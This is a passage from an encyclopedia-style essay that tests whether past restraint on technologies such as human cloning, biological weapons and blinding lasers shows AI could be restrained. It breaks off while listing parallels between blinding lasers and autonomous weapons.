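# Claimed differences between AI and the technologies societies chose to forgo

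## The argument from precedent and the replies to it

The argument from precedent, made in debates about AI policy, holds that humanity could leave some forms of AI undeveloped because it has already done so with many feasible technologies, including human cloning and advanced biological weapons. Each past case is a precedent for restraint, which here means a decision not to develop, deploy or use a technology that an actor could have pursued and had some reason to want. Critics reply with disanalogies, which are differences between the precedents and AI that they say keep the lesson from applying to AI. The argument concerns only whether restraint is possible, so one can accept it and still think restraint on AI is a bad idea.

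### The precedents on offer

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an influential early version of the argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in Wired in 2000. Joy feared that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would copy themselves and spread. He considered building defences but judged them unworkable or as dangerous as the threat. He concluded that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous. His main example was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Joy also conceded that government laboratories had developed most of the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit, a difference that still matters.

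Later writers lengthened the list. Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, proposed a hard limit on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) to keep developers from building AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He named human cloning, heritable genetic engineering, eugenics and advanced bioweapons as technologies that humanity chose not to develop or chose to stop advancing. His single-sentence list groups human cloning, which has never happened as far as anyone knows, with eugenics, which several countries practised for decades before giving it up.

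In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that restraint is ordinary. She points out that the world builds hardly any of the machines it could, mostly because nobody wants them. One of her examples is a machine that spreads caviar on roads. Such cases show little about whether societies can forgo technologies they want, so she adds technologies that she guesses are valuable and that concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed. These include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and a good deal of medical research. For example, US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

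A guess about value is weak evidence. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, uses a stricter standard. It looks for cases where an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have affected that actor directly.

Matthijs Maas surveyed a wider range of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early relative of the internet. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Maas acknowledges that motives varied. Some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, others because of institutional infighting. Worry about risk, treaty commitments, standing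 or public pressure appears to have been decisive in only a few. Those few cases are the most relevant to anyone who wants to restrain AI because of its risks. Maas suspects that many more cases have gone unrecorded, but he still expects restraint to be harder for AI.

### The claim that nobody gives up a valuable technology

Sceptics in online debates about an AI pause have argued that in the past 150 years, nobody has effectively banned a technology that was very powerful, useful in the short term, and profitable or of military value. Their opponents cite two counterexamples: human cloning and the ozone-depleting chemicals that industry once used in a huge range of products. A sceptic can answer that cloning had few customers and that the chemicals had replacements, and the debate tends to go no further.

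The idea behind the claim predates the current debate. In 1998, Andy Grove of the chip maker Intel said, "Whatever can be done, will be done." Karpf quotes him in *the myth of technological inevitability* alongside confident forecasts of human cloning from the same years, and regards talk of inevitability as a way of moving the question from "if" to "when". The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) argued against Joy in *Promise and Peril* that the new technologies were coming anyway, and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

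The fullest recent statement of this view is *The future of AI is already written*, an essay from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In it, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives determine the course of technology, so people can delay it but not choose it. Much of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

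But a list of inventions that arrived cannot show how many did not, and some that did arrive took a long time. Maas gives the example of the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733, after weavers had worked without it for some five thousand years. Grace cites penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. No one was restraining penicillin, but the delay is still evidence that people can fail to act on a large incentive for years.

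Barnett and colleagues make a narrower claim that is harder to dismiss. They argue that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Countries could hold back nuclear power because coal, gas and dams could generate electricity for nearly the same price, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They grant that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge and has been feasible for only about a generation.

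In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objects that the claim has narrowed from all technologies to those with a decisive advantage, and that it now risks being unfalsifiable because a defender can always reclassify a forgone technology as not decisive. The objection holds unless someone fixes in advance how large an advantage counts as decisive. Nuclear weapons are evidence for both sides. Their existence supports Barnett and colleagues, but most of the states that started or contemplated a programme gave it up. Whether this restraint is reassuring about AI depends on whether one determined developer would be enough to cause the harm.

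The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gave the inevitability claim its most general form, the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, people will sooner or later acquire "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could give them, unless science and technology more or less stop advancing. The conjecture doesn't specify a route to these capabilities. If society neglects one line of research, general progress will eventually open another, or make the neglected one so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

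Bostrom presents this conjecture as a substantive claim that could be false. It would be false if some important capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people could have developed one but never did, as would happen under permanent restraint. The conjecture therefore assumes that permanent restraint will fail, so using it to prove that restraint must fail is circular.

The conjecture is also weaker than it sounds, because it sets no date. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, illustrates it with Charles Babbage, who envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s; engineers had built most of one by 1991. A delay of more than a century and a half is consistent with the conjecture. Bostrom himself says that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. The conjecture is therefore compatible with a century-long halt on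 superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Sandberg nevertheless finds that none of the bans he reviews was fully effective, and he expects that somebody will sooner or later develop dangerous technologies that are cheap and easy to hide.

### Eight claimed differences

Critics can resist the argument from precedent by pointing to particular ways in which AI differs from the technologies on the lists, without relying on a general law. Sandberg's review suggests where to look for such differences. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties have a stake.

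| Claimed difference | Why critics think it matters | Case that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value | Companies and states would lose far more by forgoing AI than they lost by forgoing most earlier technologies. | Nuclear power |
| Military advantage | A state that holds back has to worry that a rival will not. | Blinding lasers; biological weapons |
| Breadth of use | AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy, so a ban would catch many harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. | Recombinant DNA |
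| Clarity of definition | A ban needs a bright line, a boundary that lets every party tell a permitted act from a forbidden one, and dangerous AI may not have one. | Blinding lasers |
| Verifiability | States keep promises more readily when they can find out whether others are keeping theirs, and software is easy to hide. | Biological weapons |
| Number of actors | Every additional developer is one more party that has to agree and one more that can cheat. | Recombinant DNA |
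| Public attitude | Moral aversion helped to hold back some technologies, and AI may not provoke enough of it. | Human reproductive cloning |
| Degree of deployment | A pre-emptive ban takes nothing away from anyone, whereas AI already has users and investors who would resist its removal. | Ozone-depleting chemicals |

### When a difference counts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an analogical argument as one that uses accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further similarity. In the argument from precedent, the further similarity is that restraint succeeds. Such arguments provide varying degrees of support, but not certainty.

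Any two technologies have endless similarities and differences, so counting them cannot show whether a precedent applies. The philosopher Paul Bartha looks instead at how the shared features connect to the feature that the argument projects onto the new case. The paper *analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* faults his account for relying on vague words such as "relevant" and "causal". That criticism is fair, but a causal reading works well enough for precedents of restraint. On that reading, a difference matters only if it bears on the cause that made restraint work.

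An invented example shows the test in use. A country once banned a weedkiller, and the ban held because only one factory could make it and inspectors visited that factory every week. Campaigners now want to ban another weedkiller. Their opponents object that the new product is a liquid rather than a powder, that it earns farmers more, and that forty workshops can make it. The change from powder to liquid is irrelevant. The forty workshops matter a great deal, because they remove what made the old ban hold. The extra profit matters less directly, by giving someone a reason to open another workshop in secret. If making the new weedkiller also produced a smell that carried for miles, that difference would also bear on what made the old ban hold, but it would help the new ban by making the workshops easier to find.

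Barnett and colleagues' argument about nuclear power passes this test, because they name a cause of restraint, cheap substitutes, and say that AI has no such substitutes. The remaining dispute is whether that is true. Aguirre believes that people could get nearly all the benefits they want from AI kept below his limit, which would make weaker AI a substitute for stronger AI. Barnett and colleagues believe that machines that replace workers will outcompete tools that assist them, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. Drago adds that a substitute need not be competitive at the start. Governments and investors funded renewable energy well before it could match fossil fuels on cost.

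Some differences may favour restraint on AI. Training the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which looks like the expensive and visible infrastructure on Sandberg's list, whereas a secret biological weapons laboratory can be much smaller. But a finished model is a file, and Sandberg recalls that the portability of computer code did much to defeat American export controls on encryption in the 1990s. The need for data centres therefore helps in limiting training, but does little to help limit models that have already leaked or open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone with suitable hardware to run.

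Who suffers the harm may also matter. AI Impacts collects cases in which an actor held back for the sake of others. Grace argues that if a superintelligence would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, building it is worth nothing even to them, and self-interest would be reason enough to stop. She acknowledges that developers might be wrong about the danger, or might care more about a scientific triumph than about later harms. This difference favours restraint only to the extent that the people in charge believe in the risk.

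### What people stopped, and for how long

Lists of precedents also mix decisions made at different stages. A halt to research keeps people from finding out how to do something. A halt to development lets them study the problem but not build a working product. A halt to deployment keeps the product out of service, and a ban on use may still allow possession. With recombinant DNA, scientists stopped certain laboratory experiments. With nuclear power, engineers know how to build reactors, but some countries choose not to have them. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids parties to use the weapons. Governments can also withhold money, as the United States did in 1996 when it barred federal funds for research that destroys human embryos, though the research continued with money from private donors and individual states.

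A precedent for restraint at one stage of a technology's development is weak evidence about restraint at another. An army that promises not to fire a weapon may keep the knowledge and the prototypes. Aguirre asks developers not to create the most powerful AI systems at all, because he thinks there is very unlikely to be a way back once they exist. Sandberg gives advocates of restraint some encouragement, as he finds that research and commercialisation are more sensitive to bans than the technologies themselves. Researchers mostly work in the open, want funding and try to obey the law, and businesses avoid lawsuits. This reasoning applies better to frontier AI companies than to a criminal who has a copy of a model.

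The two sides disagree less about duration than their rhetoric suggests. Aguirre's position is "Not now, perhaps not ever", and he leaves room to build superhuman systems later if people come to judge them safe. Grace counts three things as slowing down dangerous AI: slower progress overall, a shift of effort away from the riskier work, and a halt to some categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. None of these has to be permanent. Barnett and colleagues allow that delay may be possible and deny only that humanity can forgo a transformative technology altogether. Human cloning has been feasible for about one generation, which is long enough to be relevant to a moratorium of ten or twenty years but much too short to test whether humanity can give up a technology forever.

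## Biological weapons: a treaty without inspections and the Soviet programme that broke it

Biological weapons sicken or kill by spreading organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, or toxins, which are poisons that some organisms make. They were Joy's main example of a technology that a country had given up, and Aguirre lists them too. Sceptics also cite them, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against them and then secretly expanded its programme into the largest known.

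### Why the United States gave up its weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced all biological warfare without requiring anything from other countries in return. He told the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks and limited future work to defence.

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified papers behind the decision. They show that the review began as an effort to limit political damage. American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and in April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended a study because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes to grow. The ambassador to the United Nations also warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that his delegation would face considerable difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled, according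 to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

The review gave officials military reasons to agree with the critics. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent his former colleague Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were highly risky and of little use. Germs take days to make anyone ill, sunlight can kill them in the air, and a change of wind can carry them back to the attacker's own troops. Nixon's science advisers recommended ending the whole offensive programme and destroying the stocks. The toxin stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin, but the only agent in it that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought deserved more research was a poison meant to incapacitate people rather than kill them.

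The United States also kept its nuclear arsenal. William Safire, a Nixon speechwriter, later recalled the president saying that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon also kept herbicides and tear gas, so he compromised with his critics by giving up the weapons the military valued least. He wanted credit for the decision, and the next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved it.

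Not everyone accepts that the weapons were useless. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a massive scale, and Nixon's renunciation was partly a misleading signal to poorer countries, which might otherwise have wanted a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. The two accounts are compatible. A weapon that could empty a city may still add little to the power of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, and that country benefits if others lose interest in the weapon. Nobody can say exactly how much each motive counted, because neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. But on either account the United States gave up weapons it could easily do without, so the 1969 decision is a weak precedent for giving up a technology that a government believes it needs.

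### A ban defined by purpose

Nixon also backed a British proposal for a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time but gave way in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited using biological weapons in war but let countries make and store them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the Convention as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

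Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The article does not list forbidden organisms. A vaccine manufacturer may therefore grow anthrax bacteria, and an army laboratory may keep a small amount to test masks and detectors, but tonnes of the same bacteria would be very hard to justify. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, so a bomb designed to spread them is illegal even when empty.

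Because of this wording, the ban covers newly engineered organisms without an amendment. But outsiders cannot easily see a purpose, because biology is dual-use, meaning that it has both harmful and legitimate applications. A visitor who finds a fermenter full of anthrax bacteria still has to learn how much the plant makes and why. Nixon's own policy allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it, so two laboratories could run the same experiment, one legally and the other as a step towards a weapon.

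The treaty included no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory. Western governments doubted that inspectors would achieve much, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a technician can grow a new stock from a single vial. The United States had already given up its own weapons, so even an unverified treaty looked like a gain. A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

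Governments later accepted much more intrusion for chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, one member can demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and Wasil and colleagues note that the member being inspected cannot refuse. The biological treaty has had an annual exchange of declarations since 1987 and a support office since 2006, which opened with three full-time staff.

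### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons for decades before 1972. In 1973, the year after the Soviet Union signed the Convention, its leaders expanded the programme by creating Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose institutes and factories also worked on vaccines and drugs. Prominent scientists had argued that the new methods of molecular biology could produce better weapons. The Convention did not bind the Soviet Union until it took effect in 1975, so the programme at first undermined the treaty and only later broke it. The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three depositary governments, which handle its official paperwork.

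These dates are well established, but the size of the programme is less certain. Wasil and colleagues, relying on earlier histories, give Biopreparat more than 50,000 employees. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put its staff at about 30,000 and the whole Soviet effort, including the military laboratories, at about 60,000. The higher Biopreparat figure may therefore include people who worked elsewhere in the Soviet effort, though tens of thousands is a safe estimate. Several lines of testimony support the claim that the programme made anthrax and smallpox for weapons. The tonnages in popular accounts come largely from Alibek's memory, and outside researchers cannot check them against the military archives. The claim that Soviet engineers prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles also depends heavily on defectors' testimony.

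The best physical evidence came from an accident at an army facility. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government said in 1980 that it suspected a leak from the facility, but the Convention gave it no right to inspect the site. Meselson considered the meat explanation plausible for much of the 1980s.

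Meselson rejected that explanation after leading a team there in 1992 and 1993. The team interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead to work out where the victims had been before they fell ill, and published its findings in Science in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, sheep and cattle had died along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, shortly before the first cases. Russian pathologists had meanwhile published a study of tissue samples they had hidden from the authorities, and it showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

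The map, wind data and tissue samples together leave little doubt that a cloud of anthrax spores escaped from the facility. Meselson's team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. These figures are best treated as minimums, because the KGB had taken the hospital records. The size of the leak is much less certain. The team's estimates ranged from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, depending on how many spores they assumed it takes to infect someone. A laboratory doing purely defensive work could possess that much, so the outbreak could not by itself prove a breach of Article I.

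### Defectors, inspections and the failed protocol

Proof of the purpose came from people who had worked inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. After hearing from Pasechnik, the British and American governments privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The two sides visited some of each other's sites in 1991, but Moscow still admitted nothing. Early in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, acknowledged that the offensive programme had continued after 1972. He ordered an end to it in April and soon afterwards conceded that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russian officials have since retreated from much of this. In recent years the State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, but it has not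 published the evidence.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their biological sites to one another, starting with civilian ones. British and American teams visited former Biopreparat sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited pharmaceutical plants in the West, including some owned by the American company Pfizer. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites. Russia insisted on equal access and treated ordinary Western drug factories as suspect, while keeping its own army laboratories closed to visitors. The visits stopped in 1994, and the talks gradually ended over the next few years.

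At the same time, members of the Convention were trying to design a more permanent way to verify compliance. In 1991 they asked a group of experts to examine possible methods, and from the mid-1990s they negotiated a legally binding protocol that would have required declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

The American ambassador Donald Mahley, quoted by Wasil and colleagues, complained that the protocol would let a cheat "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". According to Wampler, the Bush administration also worried that the protocol would expose its biodefence research and companies' confidential information. A protocol strong enough to meet Mahley's complaint would have increased that exposure. The same problem had come up when Russian inspectors visited Western drug plants, and the Convention's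 members have still not solved it.

### The Convention in 2025 and 2026

For two decades after 2001, the members held no negotiations on verification. In 2022 they created a Working Group to address seven topics, including compliance and verification. Under its mandate, which appears in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the group must adopt its report by consensus, so one country can block it.

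The group's seventh session closed without a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's daily accounts of the Geneva meetings. By the following August, most delegations broadly supported the draft, and Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States then raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes a dispute over biological materials and equipment, which some countries want easier access to and others want to keep the right to refuse to export.

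When the August session ended, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The nearly finished passages on verification cover possible topics for future discussions and do not set up an inspection system. The two new bodies in the draft would review scientific developments and promote cooperation on peaceful biology. Delegates agreed to each paragraph on the assumption that the whole report would pass, so if it fails, they are not bound by the paragraphs they accepted. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". The tenth session, the last before the members review the Convention in 2027, is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session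 Program* (2026).

Governments also disagree about investigating attacks. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked the UN secretary-general in October 2026 to review the rules for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, and that these rules had not changed since 1990.

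AI has entered these talks both as a possible threat and as a possible means of verification. The Working Group's chair opened the August session by mentioning reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. President Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would develop an AI system to verify the Convention. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, a newsletter essay, treats this promise, so far unfulfilled, as a turning point. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make such weapons as "disconnected from reality". Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, counts 189 member countries and notes that the Convention still has no independent inspection body.

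### Did the ban fail?

Wasil and colleagues conclude that the Convention missed the Soviet violation because it lacked verification and relied on countries to report on themselves. The record supports them on detection. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and ran for about 16 years before Pasechnik defected, and the treaty's procedures did nothing to expose it. Few historical cases show more clearly that an unverified promise cannot stop a government determined to break it.

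Inspections might not have stopped the programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than any arms control treaty grants, and they still needed about four years to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. Routine visits to Soviet vaccine plants might have found no evidence of weapons work. The deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979 are a stronger argument for inspections. Outsiders knew where and when the deaths had occurred, so inspectors with a right to demand entry at short notice would have had something specific to look for. The Soviet Union would then have had to let them in or refuse publicly.

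Guthrie sees the same history as an underlying success. He notes that biological weapons did not become widespread as many commentators had feared, and he gives the Convention much of the credit. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, also count the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, though they acknowledge that some states violated them. They judge an agreement by whether it restrains what states do, and a treaty can restrain most of its members even if it fails to restrain one. There has been no confirmed large-scale use of biological weapons in war since Japan's attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s, and no government now openly claims a right to have them.

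It is less clear how much of this the treaty caused. Britain wound down its offensive programme in the 1950s and the United States renounced its own in 1969, so the two Western powers that did most to bring about the Convention had stopped before it existed. South Africa joined in 1975 but ran a secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq had signed but not yet ratified the Convention when it filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It did not use them in 1991, probably because it feared American retaliation. Scharre and Lamberth argue that militaries hold back in the heat of war because they fear reprisal, not because of international disapproval. The Soviet Union did not use its weapons in any confirmed attack either, though it broke the treaty by having them.

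The claim that the Convention made state programmes illegitimate is therefore better supported than the claim that it ended most of them, which goes beyond the evidence. The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all hid their programmes, whereas nuclear powers have often advertised their bombs. Secrecy makes a weapon less useful, since an army cannot openly train with a weapon it denies having, and a hidden arsenal does not deter anyone. These drawbacks may have been enough to dissuade a country with only a mild interest in starting a programme, but nobody can count the programmes that never began.

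There is also evidence that Soviet officials cheated partly because they thought the Americans were cheating. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had defied Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of agents, including smallpox and 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. He adds that the exception for defensive research left room for suspicion, and that a retired head of the American programme had claimed in 1964 that brucellosis, a bacterial disease, could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had made things worse by feeding Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme. Alibek wrote in his memoir that he believed in such a programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one.

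Biopreparat was two years old when the Senate committee published its findings, so the CIA's stock cannot explain why Soviet leaders founded it, unless their spies had learned of the stock earlier. Alibek's memoir is good evidence of what a senior manager believed, but much weaker evidence of the Politburo's views. Scientists and officers whose careers depended on the programme also had reason to believe that the Americans had one. Suspicion probably made the programme easier to defend inside the Soviet government, even if ambition had started it. Inspections can therefore be useful for reducing suspicion as well as for catching cheats, though the debate about cheating tends to overlook this. If Soviet scientists had been able to visit Fort Detrick, the centre of the old American programme, in 1975 rather than 1991, the people who wanted to keep Biopreparat would have found it harder to justify.

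### If the cheat gains a lead

The deception did little harm to the security of the Convention's other members. The Soviet Union spent heavily on weapons that it never used in a confirmed attack, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter it throughout. When Pasechnik described the programme to British intelligence in 1989, the balance of power was much the same as it would have been without Biopreparat.

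A secret AI programme could benefit its owner more than a secret biological one. A stock of anthrax is of little use until a war, and using it invites retaliation. An AI system that does research, writes software or finds weaknesses in other countries' computers is useful every day, even if its owner never attacks anyone. If such a system could also speed up the development of its successor, a violator that stayed hidden for even two years might gain a lead that honest parties could not close. Nobody has shown that an AI lead would be decisive, and rivals might catch up as they did after the first atomic bombs. But a government that believes it would be decisive will find an unverified limit unacceptable, even without proof. Military advantage is therefore the most damaging to this precedent of the eight claimed differences. A main reason for American restraint in 1969 was that biological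 weapons seemed hardly worth having, and that reason would not apply to AI.

That reason for restraint might return if leaders came to believe that a superintelligence would endanger its makers. Grace thinks self-interest would then be reason enough to stop. But the generals who worried about germs drifting with the wind based their judgement on a quarter of a century of trials, and no government has comparable experience with superintelligent systems.

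Other parts of the case apply more directly to AI. A limit on AI would probably have to permit some research on dangerous capabilities for defence, and a rival could suspect that research just as the Soviet Union suspected American biodefence. Wasil and colleagues expect any international AI agreement to need verification, and they see the same conflict between openness and secrecy that helped to defeat the protocol in 2001. AI companies have trade secrets to protect, as drug companies did, and governments would not want a model's parameters to leak through an inspection. Large data centres are harder to disguise than Biopreparat's drug factories were, but an inspector could not tell what the chips were computing just by looking at them.

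In an AI agreement, verification would probably also have to come first. Nixon could disarm and leave the question of Soviet compliance for later because he lost little if the Soviet Union cheated, but a government that expected a secret AI lead to be decisive would want to see the checks working before it stopped.

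## Blinding lasers: a narrow ban on a weapon few armies needed

The eye focuses visible light onto a small area of the retina, so a laser too weak to burn skin can still blind a person permanently. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms, agreed to ban lasers designed to do this. The ban, Protocol IV, is a rare case of countries banning a weapon before any army had used it in battle. Nobody has caught a member breaking it, and in 2015 campaigners presented it as a model for banning weapons that choose their own targets.

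### How the ban came about

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four meetings of experts on these lasers between 1989 and 1991. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memo by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, draws on the records. Participants thought the weapons would inevitably spread, partly because they would be light and easy to transport, and the ICRC later estimated that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. According to the report on the 1991 meeting, rich countries would have the weapons to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch believes this reasoning helped convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did.

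By 1995 China and the United States were developing lasers designed to injure eyesight. The Chinese arms company Norinco was already advertising the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser, to foreign buyers. The US Army planned to fit its Laser Countermeasure System to rifles. The Army described the system as a device for disabling enemy optical equipment, while Human Rights Watch warned that it could blind the people looking through that equipment.

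The ICRC campaigned with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Human Rights Watch published a report in September 1995 calling the lasers cruel and inhumane. The United States had resisted a ban, but that same month the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. American delegates then told the treaty conference that they would join an agreement if it exempted lasers for targeting, measuring distance and countering optical devices. The Army cancelled its rifle-mounted system in October, and on 13 October the conference adopted the protocol. It entered into force in 1998, though the United States did not ratify it until 2009.

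The same conference took up landmines, but delegates deadlocked on them in October 1995. On 3 May 1996, after the conference had resumed, they adopted stricter rules that limited the use of mines without banning them as a class. Armies had laid millions of mines and depended on them, whereas hardly any soldier had ever held a blinding laser. Both negotiations involved the same governments, diplomatic climate and consensus rule, so their different outcomes are unusually good evidence that military value affects what states will give up.

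### What the protocol forbids

Members may not use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions, and may not transfer them to anyone. The protocol does not forbid developing, making or storing them. It defines permanent blindness as an incurable loss of sight that leaves vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what most people can see at 200.

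The ban protects only the naked eye and eyes behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. It does not cover a laser designed to blind only people looking through binoculars or a gun sight. Armies may also use rangefinders, lasers that guide bombs, and dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. It is not a breach if a lawful laser happens to blind someone permanently, but members must take all feasible precautions to avoid this.

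Lasers that kill are legal too. Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* objects that the law may oblige armies to kill people they could have blinded instead. It also criticises the ICRC for describing blind people as virtually unable to work or live independently. The complaint has some ethical force, but the history of the ban suggests that a ban can succeed by singling out one injury that people find horrifying, even if the rule is hard to defend as a way of reducing harm.

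This wording is clear on paper but less clear in the field. A laser that dazzles a driver at a distance may destroy a retina at close range, and whether it is lawful depends on what its designers intended. Armies have had little reason to exploit this ambiguity because the permitted lasers do nearly everything they want.

### Compliance since 1995

In November 2015 the law professor Rebecca Crootof wrote that no signatory had ever violated the protocol and no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch made the stronger claim that nobody had ever produced the weapons, which is hard to reconcile with Norinco's sales campaign.

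Lasers have caused several disputes since then, but none has produced a proven breach of the protocol. In 2018 the Pentagon complained that people at China's base in Djibouti had aimed lasers at American aircraft, causing minor eye injuries to two airmen. China denied it. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a military-grade laser. China said its crew had used a hand-held speed detector and a pointer. Neither incident took place in a war, and no one confirmed permanent blindness in either. The protocol has no inspectors to settle such disputes.

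The record on use is therefore very good, but little is known about possession. It is also uncertain how much credit the protocol deserves. The Pentagon had changed its policy before the conference opened, and armies could buy dazzlers instead. Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma has restrained even states outside the protocol. This is plausible, but few of those states had a strong reason to want the weapon.

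### The 2015 argument over autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic wrote their memo for diplomats who were discussing "fully autonomous weapons", which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. They asked for formal negotiations to begin in December 2016 and produce a ban within a year or two. The memo draws five parallels with blinding lasers:

- Both weapons offend the Martens Clause, a principle dating from 1899 under which humanity and public conscience still protect people where no specific treaty applies.
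- Both threaten civilians.
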